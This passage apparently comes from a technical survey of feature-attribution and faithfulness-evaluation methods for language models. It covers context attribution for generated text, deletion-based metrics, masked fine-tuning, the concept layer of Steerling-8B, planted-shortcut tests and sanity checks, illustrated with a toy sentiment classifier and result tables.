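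The theorem extends this to any complete and linear method. A user who sees only the attributions can't be sure of doing better than random guessing at whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output depends on that feature at all in the neighbourhood of the input. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood, and that the model could be any of a rich family of functions, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size satisfy. It is a worst-case result, because the user must be right about every model in the family. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that the methods could fail on average, both in a calculation for random polynomials and in experiments on eight tabular and image data sets.

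The proof is for inputs that vary continuously, but Bilodeau and colleagues say it would carry over to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. The theorem therefore applies to embeddings, which vary continuously, and should apply when a word can be replaced with any of thousands of others. It doesn't directly apply when a word can only be present or absent, but the same problem can still occur. The toy classifier's Shapley value for "bad" is −0.5, which suggests that the review would score higher without the word, but it would actually score lower.

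They advise deciding first what one wants to know, then running the model on inputs chosen to answer that question. For example, to find out whether a prediction would stay the same without a certain sentence, one deletes the sentence and runs the model again. This approach does not provide a general-purpose importance score, and it can take many runs if the question involves combinations of words.

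*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, and a computer has checked the proof. Suppose two features carry almost the same information, and retraining produces equally good models, some of which rely more on the first feature and others more on the second. No ranking of the features can then be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. Averaging over many trained models restores stability, but only by treating the two features as tied. The limit matters for conclusions about the data or a training method, but explaining one prediction of one fixed model doesn't require stability under retraining.

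### Attribution for generated text

A language model assigns a probability to each token of its answer, based on the prompt and the tokens generated before it. For a 200-token answer to a 2,000-token prompt, scoring the effect of every earlier token on each answer token would produce about 420,000 scores. Researchers usually reduce this number by scoring whole sentences instead of tokens and measuring their effect on the probability of a whole passage. Each sentence deletion then requires only one run, because the model can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a fixed answer at once.

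Walker and Ewetz credit *ContextCite* (2024) with the term *context attribution*, which means tracing generated text back to the prompt. They class it as a surrogate method, like LIME. Many other methods apply an ordinary attribution method at each generated token and add up each prompt token's scores. Walker and Ewetz object that this misses influence that passes through the model's own earlier text. When a model reasons step by step, the final sentence may depend mostly on the previous step, which in turn depends on the prompt.

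Their method, CAGE, scores every generated unit against everything before it, including earlier generated units. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to one. The results form a graph, and the influence of the prompt is the total over all paths through it. If *A* is the matrix of direct influences, the matrix of total influences is

*A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹

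Suppose a prompt has two sentences. The model's first step depends 80% on the first sentence and 20% on the second, and its answer depends 70% on that step and 30% directly on the second sentence. Counting only direct influence on the answer gives the first sentence a score of 0. Including influence that passes through the first step gives the first sentence 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the second 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44.

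Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, they measured coverage, the fraction of necessary sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. For Qwen 3 4B, with attribution by deleting single sentences, coverage rose from 0.19 to 0.44. CAGE also did better in every deletion test, by an average of 11% on two data sets of facts and multi-step questions and by 16% on arithmetic.

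The coverage measure assumes that all necessary sentences matter about equally, which is reasonable for short arithmetic problems but not in general. Setting negative scores to zero also hides which words counted against the result. The toy review's Shapley values of 1.5, −0.5 and 2 would become 0.43, 0 and 0.57, so "bad" would appear to have had no effect. Walker and Ewetz accept this loss because negative values made the totals unstable, and they present the graph as a simplified account of influence rather than a description of the model's internal computation.

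Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure the influence of one reasoning step on another. Their method, AttriCoT, splits the prompt and the model's output into units, deletes one unit at a time, and records the average log-probability of the tokens in every later unit. It then fits a linear formula for each output unit:

log-probability of unit *t* = constant + sum of the weights of the earlier units that are present

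Each run gives the log-probabilities of all later units at once, so the number of runs grows linearly with the number of units. A problem with 10 sentences and 90 reasoning steps needs about 100 runs, enough to score every step's influence on every later step.

Wei and colleagues compared methods on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters by removing the units each method ranked highest and measuring how far the log-probability fell. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for a set of school mathematics problems; higher is better. Thought Anchors, the closest earlier method, also masks one sentence at a time but measures the change in the whole distribution over next tokens.

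| Reasoning model | AttriCoT | Thought Anchors (better version) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Llama-8B | 231.0 | 195.6 | 18% |
| DS-Qwen-14B | 216.7 | 181.8 | 19% |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 138.6 | 123.4 | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 166.6 | 161.3 | 3% |

On logic puzzles the two methods performed nearly equally well, and Thought Anchors did slightly better for one model. The test probably favours AttriCoT, because the test and AttriCoT both remove units and measure the fall in the same log-probability.

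The scores also suggest that the prompt's influence on these models is strong at the start of their reasoning, declines, and rises again somewhere between the middle and four-fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues think, but have not yet confirmed, that the models return to the question to check an answer they have reached.

Because AttriCoT keeps the later steps as the model wrote them, it can't show what the model would have written if an earlier step had been missing. That would require regenerating the rest of the reasoning many times, which takes much more computation. The basic version also has the same weakness as leaving out one word at a time. If a model states an intermediate result twice, deleting either statement may change little, and both will look unimportant. Wei and colleagues tried adding runs with two units deleted, which doubled the computation and improved the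 results on the mathematics problems by less than 1%. The extra runs could not fully fix this weakness because a linear formula has no term for two steps that can replace each other.

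## Testing an explanation by deleting or keeping the highlighted words

For the toy review, leaving one word out gives "not" the highest score, while Shapley values give "enjoyable" the highest. Both calculations are correct, so deciding which word to highlight for a user requires a test of faithfulness. The usual test is to delete either the highlighted words or all the others and measure how much the prediction changes.

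### Why every test is indirect

Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as an accurate account of how the model reached its output, but their definition doesn't include a way to measure faithfulness. In the same paper, they list three assumptions behind the tests then in use. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. An explanation that can itself make predictions, such as a small decision tree that imitates a network, would then be unfaithful wherever the two disagree. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs, so an explanation that changes completely after a trivial edit to the input is suspect. The third, which both heat maps and deletion tests depend on, is that some words matter more than others and that words contribute independently.

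All three are open to doubt. Wiegreffe and Pinter, for example, trained models that reached nearly the same decisions with quite different attention weights.

Researchers rely on such assumptions because nobody has the correct explanation of a real model to compare with. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, discuss substitutes for one. Comparing two attribution methods with each other, as Jain and Wallace did, helps only if at least one is already known to be faithful. Comparing the explanations for a sentence and its translation fails if the model has learned a false clue in only one language, because faithful explanations would then differ. Planting a known cause in the data gives a correct answer to check against, but only for models trained on the altered data. Deletion works on any classifier and any text, which largely explains its popularity.

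### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues defined the two standard measures for their ERASER collection. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for the full text. Then

comprehensiveness = *p*(full text) − *p*(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = *p*(full text) − *p*(highlighted words alone)

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because deleting it makes the model's prediction much less probable, and low sufficiency, because keeping only the highlight reduces that probability very little. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a low score means that the highlight suffices. Some papers reverse the measure so that higher is better.

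The toy classifier is simple enough to give both numbers for every possible highlight. Its probability of "positive" for the full review is 0.95.

| Highlighted words | *p* without them | Comprehensiveness | *p* with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| bad | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| enjoyable | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| not, bad | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
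| not, enjoyable | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| bad, enjoyable | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| all three | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0 |

If the highlight may contain only one word, "not" scores best on comprehensiveness because "bad" counts as criticism once "not" is deleted, even though "not" does nothing by itself. "Enjoyable" scores best on sufficiency because it is enough for a confident answer, although the review stays fairly positive without it. The two measures therefore disagree in the same way as the attribution methods.

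The two-word highlight "not bad" has a comprehensiveness of only 0.07, although the classifier certainly uses the phrase, because "enjoyable" supports the same answer without it. Highlighting "not" and "enjoyable" instead gives 0.83, which is more than the 0.45 for deleting the entire review, because deleting those two words leaves "bad", which on its own pushes the classifier towards "negative". A highlight can therefore get a higher comprehensiveness score by leaving out words that support the opposite answer, even when this splits a phrase.

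An attribution method ranks the words, and any single cut-off might favor one method by chance. DeYoung and colleagues therefore average each measure over several highlight lengths, from 1% to 50% of the tokens. In the toy review, we can average over the top word and the top two words. The ranking from leaving one word out then has a comprehensiveness of 0.64 and a sufficiency of 0.26, while the Shapley ranking has 0.53 and 0.07. Of the six possible orders of the three words, the leave-one-out ranking has the highest average comprehensiveness and the Shapley ranking has the lowest average sufficiency, so even after averaging, no order is best on both measures.

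Sun concludes that no single measure is enough for every task and application. High scores also mean less when developers train a system on the same measures, as Chan and colleagues did with UNIREX.

### Texts with holes in them

The toy formula defines an output for every combination of words, so any change in its output comes only from the words removed. For a neural network, deletion tests have the same weakness as leaving one word out. A text with missing words is out of distribution, and that may cause part of any fall in probability.

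In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) took questions about a passage and repeatedly deleted the word that mattered least to the model's answer, for as long as the answer stayed the same. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to the single word "did", yet the model's confidence in its answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, questions in the data set shrank from 11.5 words to 2.3.

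The formula above gives "did" a sufficiency of −0.13, which is better than the perfect score of 0. The model may have found its answer in the passage and hardly used the question, in which case the test has uncovered something true. But the model may also be badly calibrated on one-word questions because it has never seen any, and then its confidence of 0.91 means very little. We can't tell which from the number alone. Feng and colleagues then trained their models to be less certain about such fragments. After that, the shortened questions were longer and made more sense to people, which suggests that misplaced confidence was at least part of the cause.

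In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) turned this into a general objection. Training does little to constrain how a network responds to unfamiliar inputs, so its output on them depends partly on accidents such as the random starting weights. An explanation that scores well on such inputs may reflect those accidents. There is also no standard way to remove a word. Researchers can delete it, replace it with a mask token or set its embedding to zeros, and a model may respond differently to each.

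### Retraining the model

If a model does badly on texts with deleted words because it isn't used to the gaps, one can train a new model on such texts. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) proposed this approach for image recognition and called it ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For text, one ranks the words of every training and test example by importance, deletes the top 10%, trains a new model on what remains, and repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on. If the ranking found the important words, the new models should be less accurate than models trained on texts with the same share of words deleted at random.

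The newly trained models can handle text with missing words, but they are not the model that needed explaining. Madsen and colleagues list this as one of several drawbacks. Another is the amount of training required, since comparing nine attribution methods at ten levels of deletion with five random seeds would take 450 training runs.

Retraining can also leak the label to the new model. If the ranking was computed for the correct label, the positions of the missing words may depend on that label, and the new model can learn to predict the label from those positions. A selector and predictor exploit the same kind of signal when the selector's choice of words comes to encode the label.

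Redundant words can have the opposite effect and make a good ranking look useless. If a review contains both "great" and "superb", deleting one doesn't make the retrained model less accurate, because it can still use the other. Earlier work by Madsen's group dealt with this by recomputing the ranking after each round of deletions, so that "superb" moves to the top once "great" has gone. This recursive version of ROAR evaluates attribution methods more fairly but still has the other problems. Both versions measure whether a method finds words that are informative to models of a given kind, so neither is a test of one deployed model.

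### Partial masks, random baselines and normalised scores

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, keep the original model and remove only part of each token, by setting random coordinates of its embedding to zero. If a token has an attribution score of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the sufficiency test keeps each coordinate with a probability of 0.7, and the comprehensiveness test keeps each with a probability of 0.3. This uses the whole range of scores, whereas a cut-off would treat words just above and just below it as opposites.

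It is less clear that the result resembles the model's training inputs. BERT's training zeroes some coordinates at random to prevent overfitting, but only about a tenth of them, so a vector that has lost 70% of its entries is still unlike those used in training. Zhao and Aletras judged their measures by how often they scored a real attribution method above a random one, and the gentler measures did so more consistently. This supports the gentler measures only if the real methods do identify important words better than random ones.

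Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT classifiers on one collection of reviews and tested explanations on that collection and on others. The scores were often higher on the unfamiliar reviews, although they had expected the explanations to get worse there. The table gives some of their average comprehensiveness scores. "Scaled attention" multiplies each attention weight by its gradient.

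| Trained on | Tested on | Random words | Attention | Integrated gradients | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Yelp | IMDB film reviews | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Amazon, instruments | Amazon, instruments | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Amazon, instruments | Amazon, groceries | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

Randomly chosen words also scored higher on the film reviews. A random highlight can't have become more faithful, so some of the rise must come from how the model reacts to deletions in those texts. On the Amazon reviews, attention did no better than chance on the kind of text the model was trained on, and worse than chance on other text. Scaled attention beat chance in every comparison. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend always reporting the random score and trusting a method only to the extent that it beats that score.

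A raw score also depends on how confident the model is. If every number in the toy formula were doubled, the classifier would make the same decisions for the same reasons, but its probabilities would lie closer to 0 and 1. The average comprehensiveness would rise from 0.64 to 0.74, so the second classifier's explanations would look more faithful even though the ranking was the same.

Chrysostomou and Aletras divide comprehensiveness by the fall in probability for an input of all zeros, intending to keep the score between 0 and 1. In the toy review that fall is 0.45, so "not" gets a normalised score of 1. But "not" and "enjoyable" together get 1.84, because leaving only "bad" lowers the probability more than leaving nothing.

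In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin and colleagues (2025) search for the rankings with the highest and lowest average scores for each model and text. They try every order when the text is short and approximate when it isn't, then rescale the method's score so that the lowest possible score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In the toy review, the limits for comprehensiveness are 0.07 and 0.64. Leaving one word out reaches the upper limit, so it gets 1 for both the original classifier and the doubled one, while the Shapley ranking gets 0.80 for the original. Edin and colleagues found that normalizing could overturn earlier conclusions about which models had the more faithful explanations. It doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar texts, because the search for the limits uses the same texts with words deleted.

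### Making a missing word a normal input

Madsen and colleagues change the model before explaining its decisions. They use RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that was trained to fill in masked tokens and so should, in principle, be able to handle them. But that training masked only about 15% of the tokens, while a deletion test may mask all of them. Ordinary fine-tuning on a task such as sentiment also includes no masks, so the model tends to lose this ability.

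Their remedy, *masked fine-tuning*, changes one step. Half of each training batch stays the same. For each text in the other half, the program picks a random percentage between 0% and 100% and masks that percentage of the tokens, chosen at random, without changing the correct label. The model learns to predict the label as well as it can from the remaining tokens. Because the masks are random, their positions contain no information about the label.

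Across 16 classification data sets, masked fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on complete texts, although training took up to about twice as long and was sometimes unstable for the larger model on artificial stories. When every token is masked, only the length of the text remains, and a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with masked fine-tuning met this standard, but ordinary fine-tuned models did worse.

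Training on random masks might not prepare a model for the masks in a real test, which fall on the words that matter most. Madsen and colleagues therefore recorded the distribution of values inside the network on randomly masked texts, then checked whether the values looked unusual on texts masked according to each attribution method. After masked fine-tuning, these texts consistently passed, except on a few data sets at 100% masking, where the check had few examples. The check goes further than earlier deletion studies did, but passing one statistical test doesn't prove that the inputs are normal to the model.

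This let them run the deletion test on the model itself. They masked the top-ranked tokens, recomputed the ranking, and repeated this until every token was masked. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's performance under random masking and under each method's masking. Methods "with sign" separate words that support the answer from words that count against it, while the others use only the size of the effect.

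| Method | SST (sentiment) | bAbI-2 (questions about artificial stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, size only | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × embedding, size only | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient × embedding, with sign | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients, size only | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Integrated gradients, with sign | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leaving one word out, size only | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Leaving one word out, with sign | 51.6 | 40.2 |
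| Search for the most damaging order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Masking everything at the first step would score about 30 on either data set. The methods that score higher remove the supporting words and leave the opposing ones, which pushes the model to the wrong answer, as with "not" and "enjoyable" in the toy review. It is debatable whether this makes the methods more faithful or just better at scoring well on the test, and Madsen and colleagues leave that question to the reader.

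They conclude that methods which mask words are consistently more faithful than gradients. The sentiment results support this, but on the artificial stories integrated gradients did just as well as leaving one word out. The test also favours the masking methods because they measure the same kind of change as it does, and the search in the last row optimises the test score directly. The −3.7 is perhaps the most useful result for a practitioner, because it shows that the signed version of a common method, multiplying gradients by embeddings, did worse than picking words at random on this sentiment model.

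Madsen and colleagues can't show that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful, because they have no valid test of faithfulness for models trained without it. They also tested only masked language models that classify texts, whereas the models most people use write text one token at a time and usually have no mask token.

### Steerling-8B and the two conditions

A text generator can be trained with masks from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a *diffusion* language model. It writes text in blocks of 64 masked positions, filling in the ones it is most confident about first. During training, a random share of each block is masked, so the training includes gaps of every size. When the team later trained the model to follow instructions, they masked tokens in the user's messages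 as well as in the answers, so that a gap in a prompt would remain a normal input.

The team also offers a stricter definition of faithfulness. It is always relative to a stated set of interventions, such as masking single tokens, and it has two conditions:

- *Agreement*: the attribution scores predict what each intervention does to the output, to within a stated tolerance.
- *Validity*: training has prepared the model for the inputs or internal states that the interventions create.

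The toy classifier shows why the definition has to include the set of interventions. The leave-one-out scores of 3, 1 and 2 exactly predict the effect of deleting any single word, but they predict a drop of 4 for deleting "not bad", when the actual drop is 1. The Shapley values of 1.5, −0.5 and 2 correctly predict the drop for "not bad", but they predict a drop of 1.5 for deleting "not" alone, when the actual drop is 3. Each method predicts some deletions correctly and others incorrectly, so a claim that either is faithful needs to specify which deletions it covers.

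Most problems with deletion tests are problems of validity. Gradients usually have a problem with agreement instead, because they measure the effect of tiny changes to the input, while users want to know the effect of whole words.

Steerling-8B applies integrated gradients to input words, with the mask token's embedding as the baseline. This is better than a baseline of zeros, because the model has learned what a mask stands for. Only the two ends of the path from mask to word are states the model was trained on, although the team describes the whole path that way. In training, a position contains either a mask or a token, never a vector between them. Masking the word outright and measuring the change would more clearly satisfy validity.

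### A layer of named concepts

The other part of the design is the concept layer near the output, which rebuilds the hidden state as a sum:

state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has a learned direction, and the layer adds these directions in proportion to how active the concepts are. There are 33,732 named concepts, from a library the team built by having language models tag millions of documents, and about 101,000 unnamed ones, which the model learned without preset meanings. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at a position. The model computes the token scores from this state using only multiplication and addition, so each token's score splits exactly into contributions from single concepts and the remainder. Removing one concept from the sum changes the score by exactly its contribution, so the predicted and measured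 changes agree perfectly for this intervention.

Suppose the named concepts add 4 points to a token's score, the unnamed ones add 3 and the remainder adds 1. The team's measure of coverage would be 7/8, or 0.875, although only half of the score comes from named concepts. The team measured coverage of 0.876 for the base model and 0.893 after instruction training. Because the coverage measure counts both named and unnamed concepts, it is an upper limit on how much of the output anyone can put into words.

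A name can also be incomplete. In the team's example, a "sports" concept has picked up information about gender, so its contribution to the score would be calculated correctly and still mislead the reader. A language model compared the named concepts with the tokens they promote and gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5. People helped to check the library itself. They saw only the words typical of each of 100 concepts, and recognised a clear idea in 55% of their responses and none in 17%. Named and unnamed concepts are supposed to carry separate information, but the penalty that measures their overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training.

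Changes that a model was not trained on can also cause problems when they are made to its hidden states. Steerling-8B is meant to be steerable by adding a concept's direction to these states, but this worked poorly after the first stage of training. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the direction was added, and text quality dropped. Training had not included such additions, so they were as unfamiliar to the model as holes in a text are to an ordinary classifier. The team then added four short training phases with injected concepts. On scales from 0 to 2, the presence of the intended concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 and text quality from 0.97 to 1.06. Combined, these scores were about as good as the earlier version's when the team described the concept in the prompt instead.

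The gap of roughly 10% to models trained with far more computation was measured on seven benchmarks, where the base model averaged 51.6% and six open models of similar size averaged about 58%. The strongest of the six, OLMo 2, reached 67.3%. The gap was larger after instruction training, when the model scored 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models scored about 45%. The difference in computation makes it hard to say how much of either gap comes from the interpretable design.

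The team says explicitly that its definition does not cover every neuron or attention head. The exact accounting starts from the final hidden state, after the transformer has done nearly all of its computation. If the concept "film criticism" adds 2 points to the next token's score, the layer shows that contribution, but not how the earlier layers determined that the concept applied. Input attribution is meant to connect the output to the words of the prompt, but none of the four interpretability measures the team tracked during training covers it. Users of the released model can test it by masking a word and comparing the change in the score with that word's attribution.

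## Testing highlights on cases where the cause is known

We can check any explanation of the toy classifier against its formula. Nobody has such a formula for a real model, but researchers can create cases where they know the decisive words in advance. They can plant a clue in the training data, or give a model a text that contradicts the answer it would otherwise give. Then they check whether an attribution method highlights the decisive words.

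### A made-up token that decides the label

A *shortcut* is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the developer wanted the model to learn. For example, sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews learn to largely ignore the rest of the text if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) examines which attribution methods would help a developer find a shortcut. Given the same sentence and BERT model, one common method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, two others gave it the lowest, and a fourth gave it a middling score.

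They added special tokens to the vocabulary, such as #0 and #1, that no real text contained. To make an artificial example, they copied a random text from the data, inserted special tokens at random positions, and set the label by one of these rules:

- *Single token*: #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- *Token in context*: #0 and #1 have these meanings only if another special token is also present.
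- *Ordered pair*: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

These examples made each data set 20% larger. For the two-token rules, some ordinary texts also had one special token added without a change of label, so the model could not succeed by checking for only one of the two tokens.

Next, they checked that the models used the rule. On test texts that all contained planted tokens, models trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, so the other words did not help predict these labels. Accuracy on unaltered texts hardly changed.

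The score is *precision*, the share of top-ranked tokens that are planted ones, counting the top token for the first rule and the top two for the others. The table gives precision on SST for BERT and for an LSTM, a recurrent network:

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
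| Gradient, average of its entries | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × embedding | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients from zeros | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The length of the gradient was the best method for BERT, and its precision stayed between 0.87 and 0.99 on film reviews about ten times as long as the SST texts. For the LSTM, it typically found only one of two planted tokens. The results of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. With BERT and a single planted token, a baseline of padding tokens raised precision from 0.29 to 0.79 on SST but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.28 on the long reviews. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference.

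A method that handled one rule well could fail on another. Multiplying gradients by embeddings always found the planted token when the LSTM was trained on the single-token rule. With the token-in-context rule on long reviews, the method's precision was 0.35, and a user would have had to read an average of 212 tokens down its ranking to find both planted tokens, compared with 161 for a random ranking.

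In the masking test of Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, gradient size did much worse on SST than leaving one word out. The results for BERT may differ so much because a planted token outweighs everything else in the text, so a method only has to find the largest influence. In an ordinary review, the method must also separate words that support the answer from words that oppose it.

Both kinds of model are now old, and Bastings and colleagues trained each version only once, so the exact ranking of methods is mainly of historical interest. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) also altered data sets to create a known cause, and found deficiencies in gradient-based maps, attention weights and models that select words before making a decision.

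### Actor names as clues

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names, which occur in real text, unlike a token such as #0. They replaced names in film reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. With planted names in only 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the "positive" actor into negative reviews lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%, and inserting the "negative" actor into positive reviews lowered it from 84% to 54%.

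They traced the effect by copying activations from a run with the planted name into a run with a neutral one. Copying only the path from the first feed-forward block through a few late attention heads reproduced 57% of the loss in accuracy on positive reviews. They then used this result to build an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). HTA picks the heads that push most strongly towards a label. For each token, it multiplies the attention from each of these heads by the label information that head would take from the token's state.

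The comparison measured how well each method's scores separated the planted name from random names. By one measure, HTA and LIME did about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two groups of scores and needed only one run of the model, while LIME needed 3,000. Switching off the heads that HTA identified reduced the average loss caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6.

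HTA had an advantage because Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying this shortcut. They warn that HTA could mislead when a model processes a sentence in full instead of relying on a shortcut. The state at the full stop may then contain the meaning of the whole sentence, so HTA would highlight the full stop.

### Scrambling the model's weights

A weaker test doesn't require a known cause. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the explanation. An explanation that stays the same doesn't depend on what the model learned. A program that highlights every adjective would fail this test, because it would pick "bad" and "enjoyable" from the toy review whatever numbers we put in the formula. In a second version, they compared the explanations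 with those for a network that had memorised randomly shuffled labels.

The experiments all used images. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same picture before and after the scrambling, much as a program that traces outlines would. The picture from plain gradients changed. The picture from integrated gradients still looked like the original, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the answer no longer matched.

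Passing the weight-randomization test is weak evidence that a method works, since a method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass too. Failing isn't always conclusive either, because the result depends partly on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes specially built tasks on which Guided Backpropagation passed.

The first results for text were encouraging. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomized the layers of a BERT sentiment classifier, starting from the top. The integrated gradients scores changed as soon as the top layer was random, and their typical similarity to the original scores was close to zero, though the averages covered only ten sentences. For images, the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, which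 keeps the outline visible. For text, it adds up the products over all coordinates of an embedding, so the positive and negative ones largely cancel.

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021), Zafar, Donini and colleagues got less reassuring results from four transformers and four data sets. They trained each classifier twice, with different random starting weights in the top layers, and made another copy with random, untrained top layers. They then compared lists of the top quarter of tokens, dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either. Two unrelated lists would score about 14%.

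| Method | Two trained models | Trained and scrambled model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| Gradient, averaged over noisy copies of the input | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

For plain gradients, randomizing the top layer changed the highlights no more than a second training run did. But the randomized model kept its pretrained lower layers, which do most of the computation. Zafar and colleagues also used only the size of the gradient-based scores, not their sign. A random top layer can easily switch a word from supporting a decision to opposing it, and unsigned scores don't show that change. This probably explains much of the difference from Kokhlikyan and colleagues' result.

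They also found that highlights for the scrambled model beat random ones in a deletion test, and counted this as a failure, which seems too strict. A scrambled model still computes its output from the words, so a faithful method should find the words that the model responds to. Two models with the same predictions can also use different words. *More Than Words* (2021) repeats both comparisons with whole sentences, and the highlights were usually more stable. In one comparison of two trained models, the top quarter of sentences was identical for 53% of the texts, though agreement is easier when a text has only a few sentences to rank.

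The same check can be applied to sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. In many settings, the automatic scores for readability and reconstruction were similar to those for trained transformers. In *SAEBench* (2025), however, most of the measures based on labelled data did distinguish a trained model from a random one.

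### Whether an answer came from the text or from memory

A language model that is given a document and a question may answer from the document or from what it learned in training. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025; published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026) presents a way to test which source the model used without retraining it.

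Researchers first ask the model a question without any document. For example, it answers "Newport" when asked where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. They then add a passage that places the headquarters in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", it used the passage, and if it still answers "Newport", it used its memory. They keep only questions where the passage contradicts the model's first answer, since otherwise the second answer wouldn't show which one the model used.

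The framework has four set-ups: one contradicting passage, one irrelevant passage that contains a tempting wrong answer, two passages that contradict the model in different ways, and one irrelevant passage followed by a contradicting one. Both pairs are also tested in reverse order. The questions come from four data sets. Passages average about 40 tokens in two of them and are usually around 600 or 700 tokens in the others. The models are GPT2-XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

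They compared four methods:

- *Ablation* is leaving one word out, with a padding token in its place.
- *Integrated gradients* starts from a text of padding tokens and takes ten steps.
- *Attention* uses the weights of one influential head in the last layer.
- *MechLight*, their own method, searches every layer for the head that most raises the model's answer relative to the rival answer, and highlights the tokens that head attends to.

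A user sees only a few highlights, so the main tests use the top five tokens. One test measures how much their scores reduce uncertainty about the source of the answer, where 100% would mean that the highlights always reveal the source. Another test uses the full ranking. It divides 1 by the position of the answer token, such as "Ankara", and averages the results over all the texts. If the token came first, second and tenth in three texts, the average would be (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.53.

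| Method | Uncertainty removed: passage or memory | Uncertainty removed: which of two passages | Answer token, one passage | Answer token, two passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 | 0.526 |
| Ablation | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 | varied widely |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | lower | 0.310 | 0.436 |
| Attention | about 9% | lower | 0.147 | 0.162 |

(The first and third columns are for a contradicting passage.)

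Sun and colleagues consider MechLight the best method overall, but even MechLight left at least three-quarters of the uncertainty unresolved. Integrated gradients often ranked the answer token high, but its rankings gave little indication of whether the model had used the passage. If a method highlights "Ankara" both when the model repeats it and when the model ignores it, a user can't tell from the highlight which happened.

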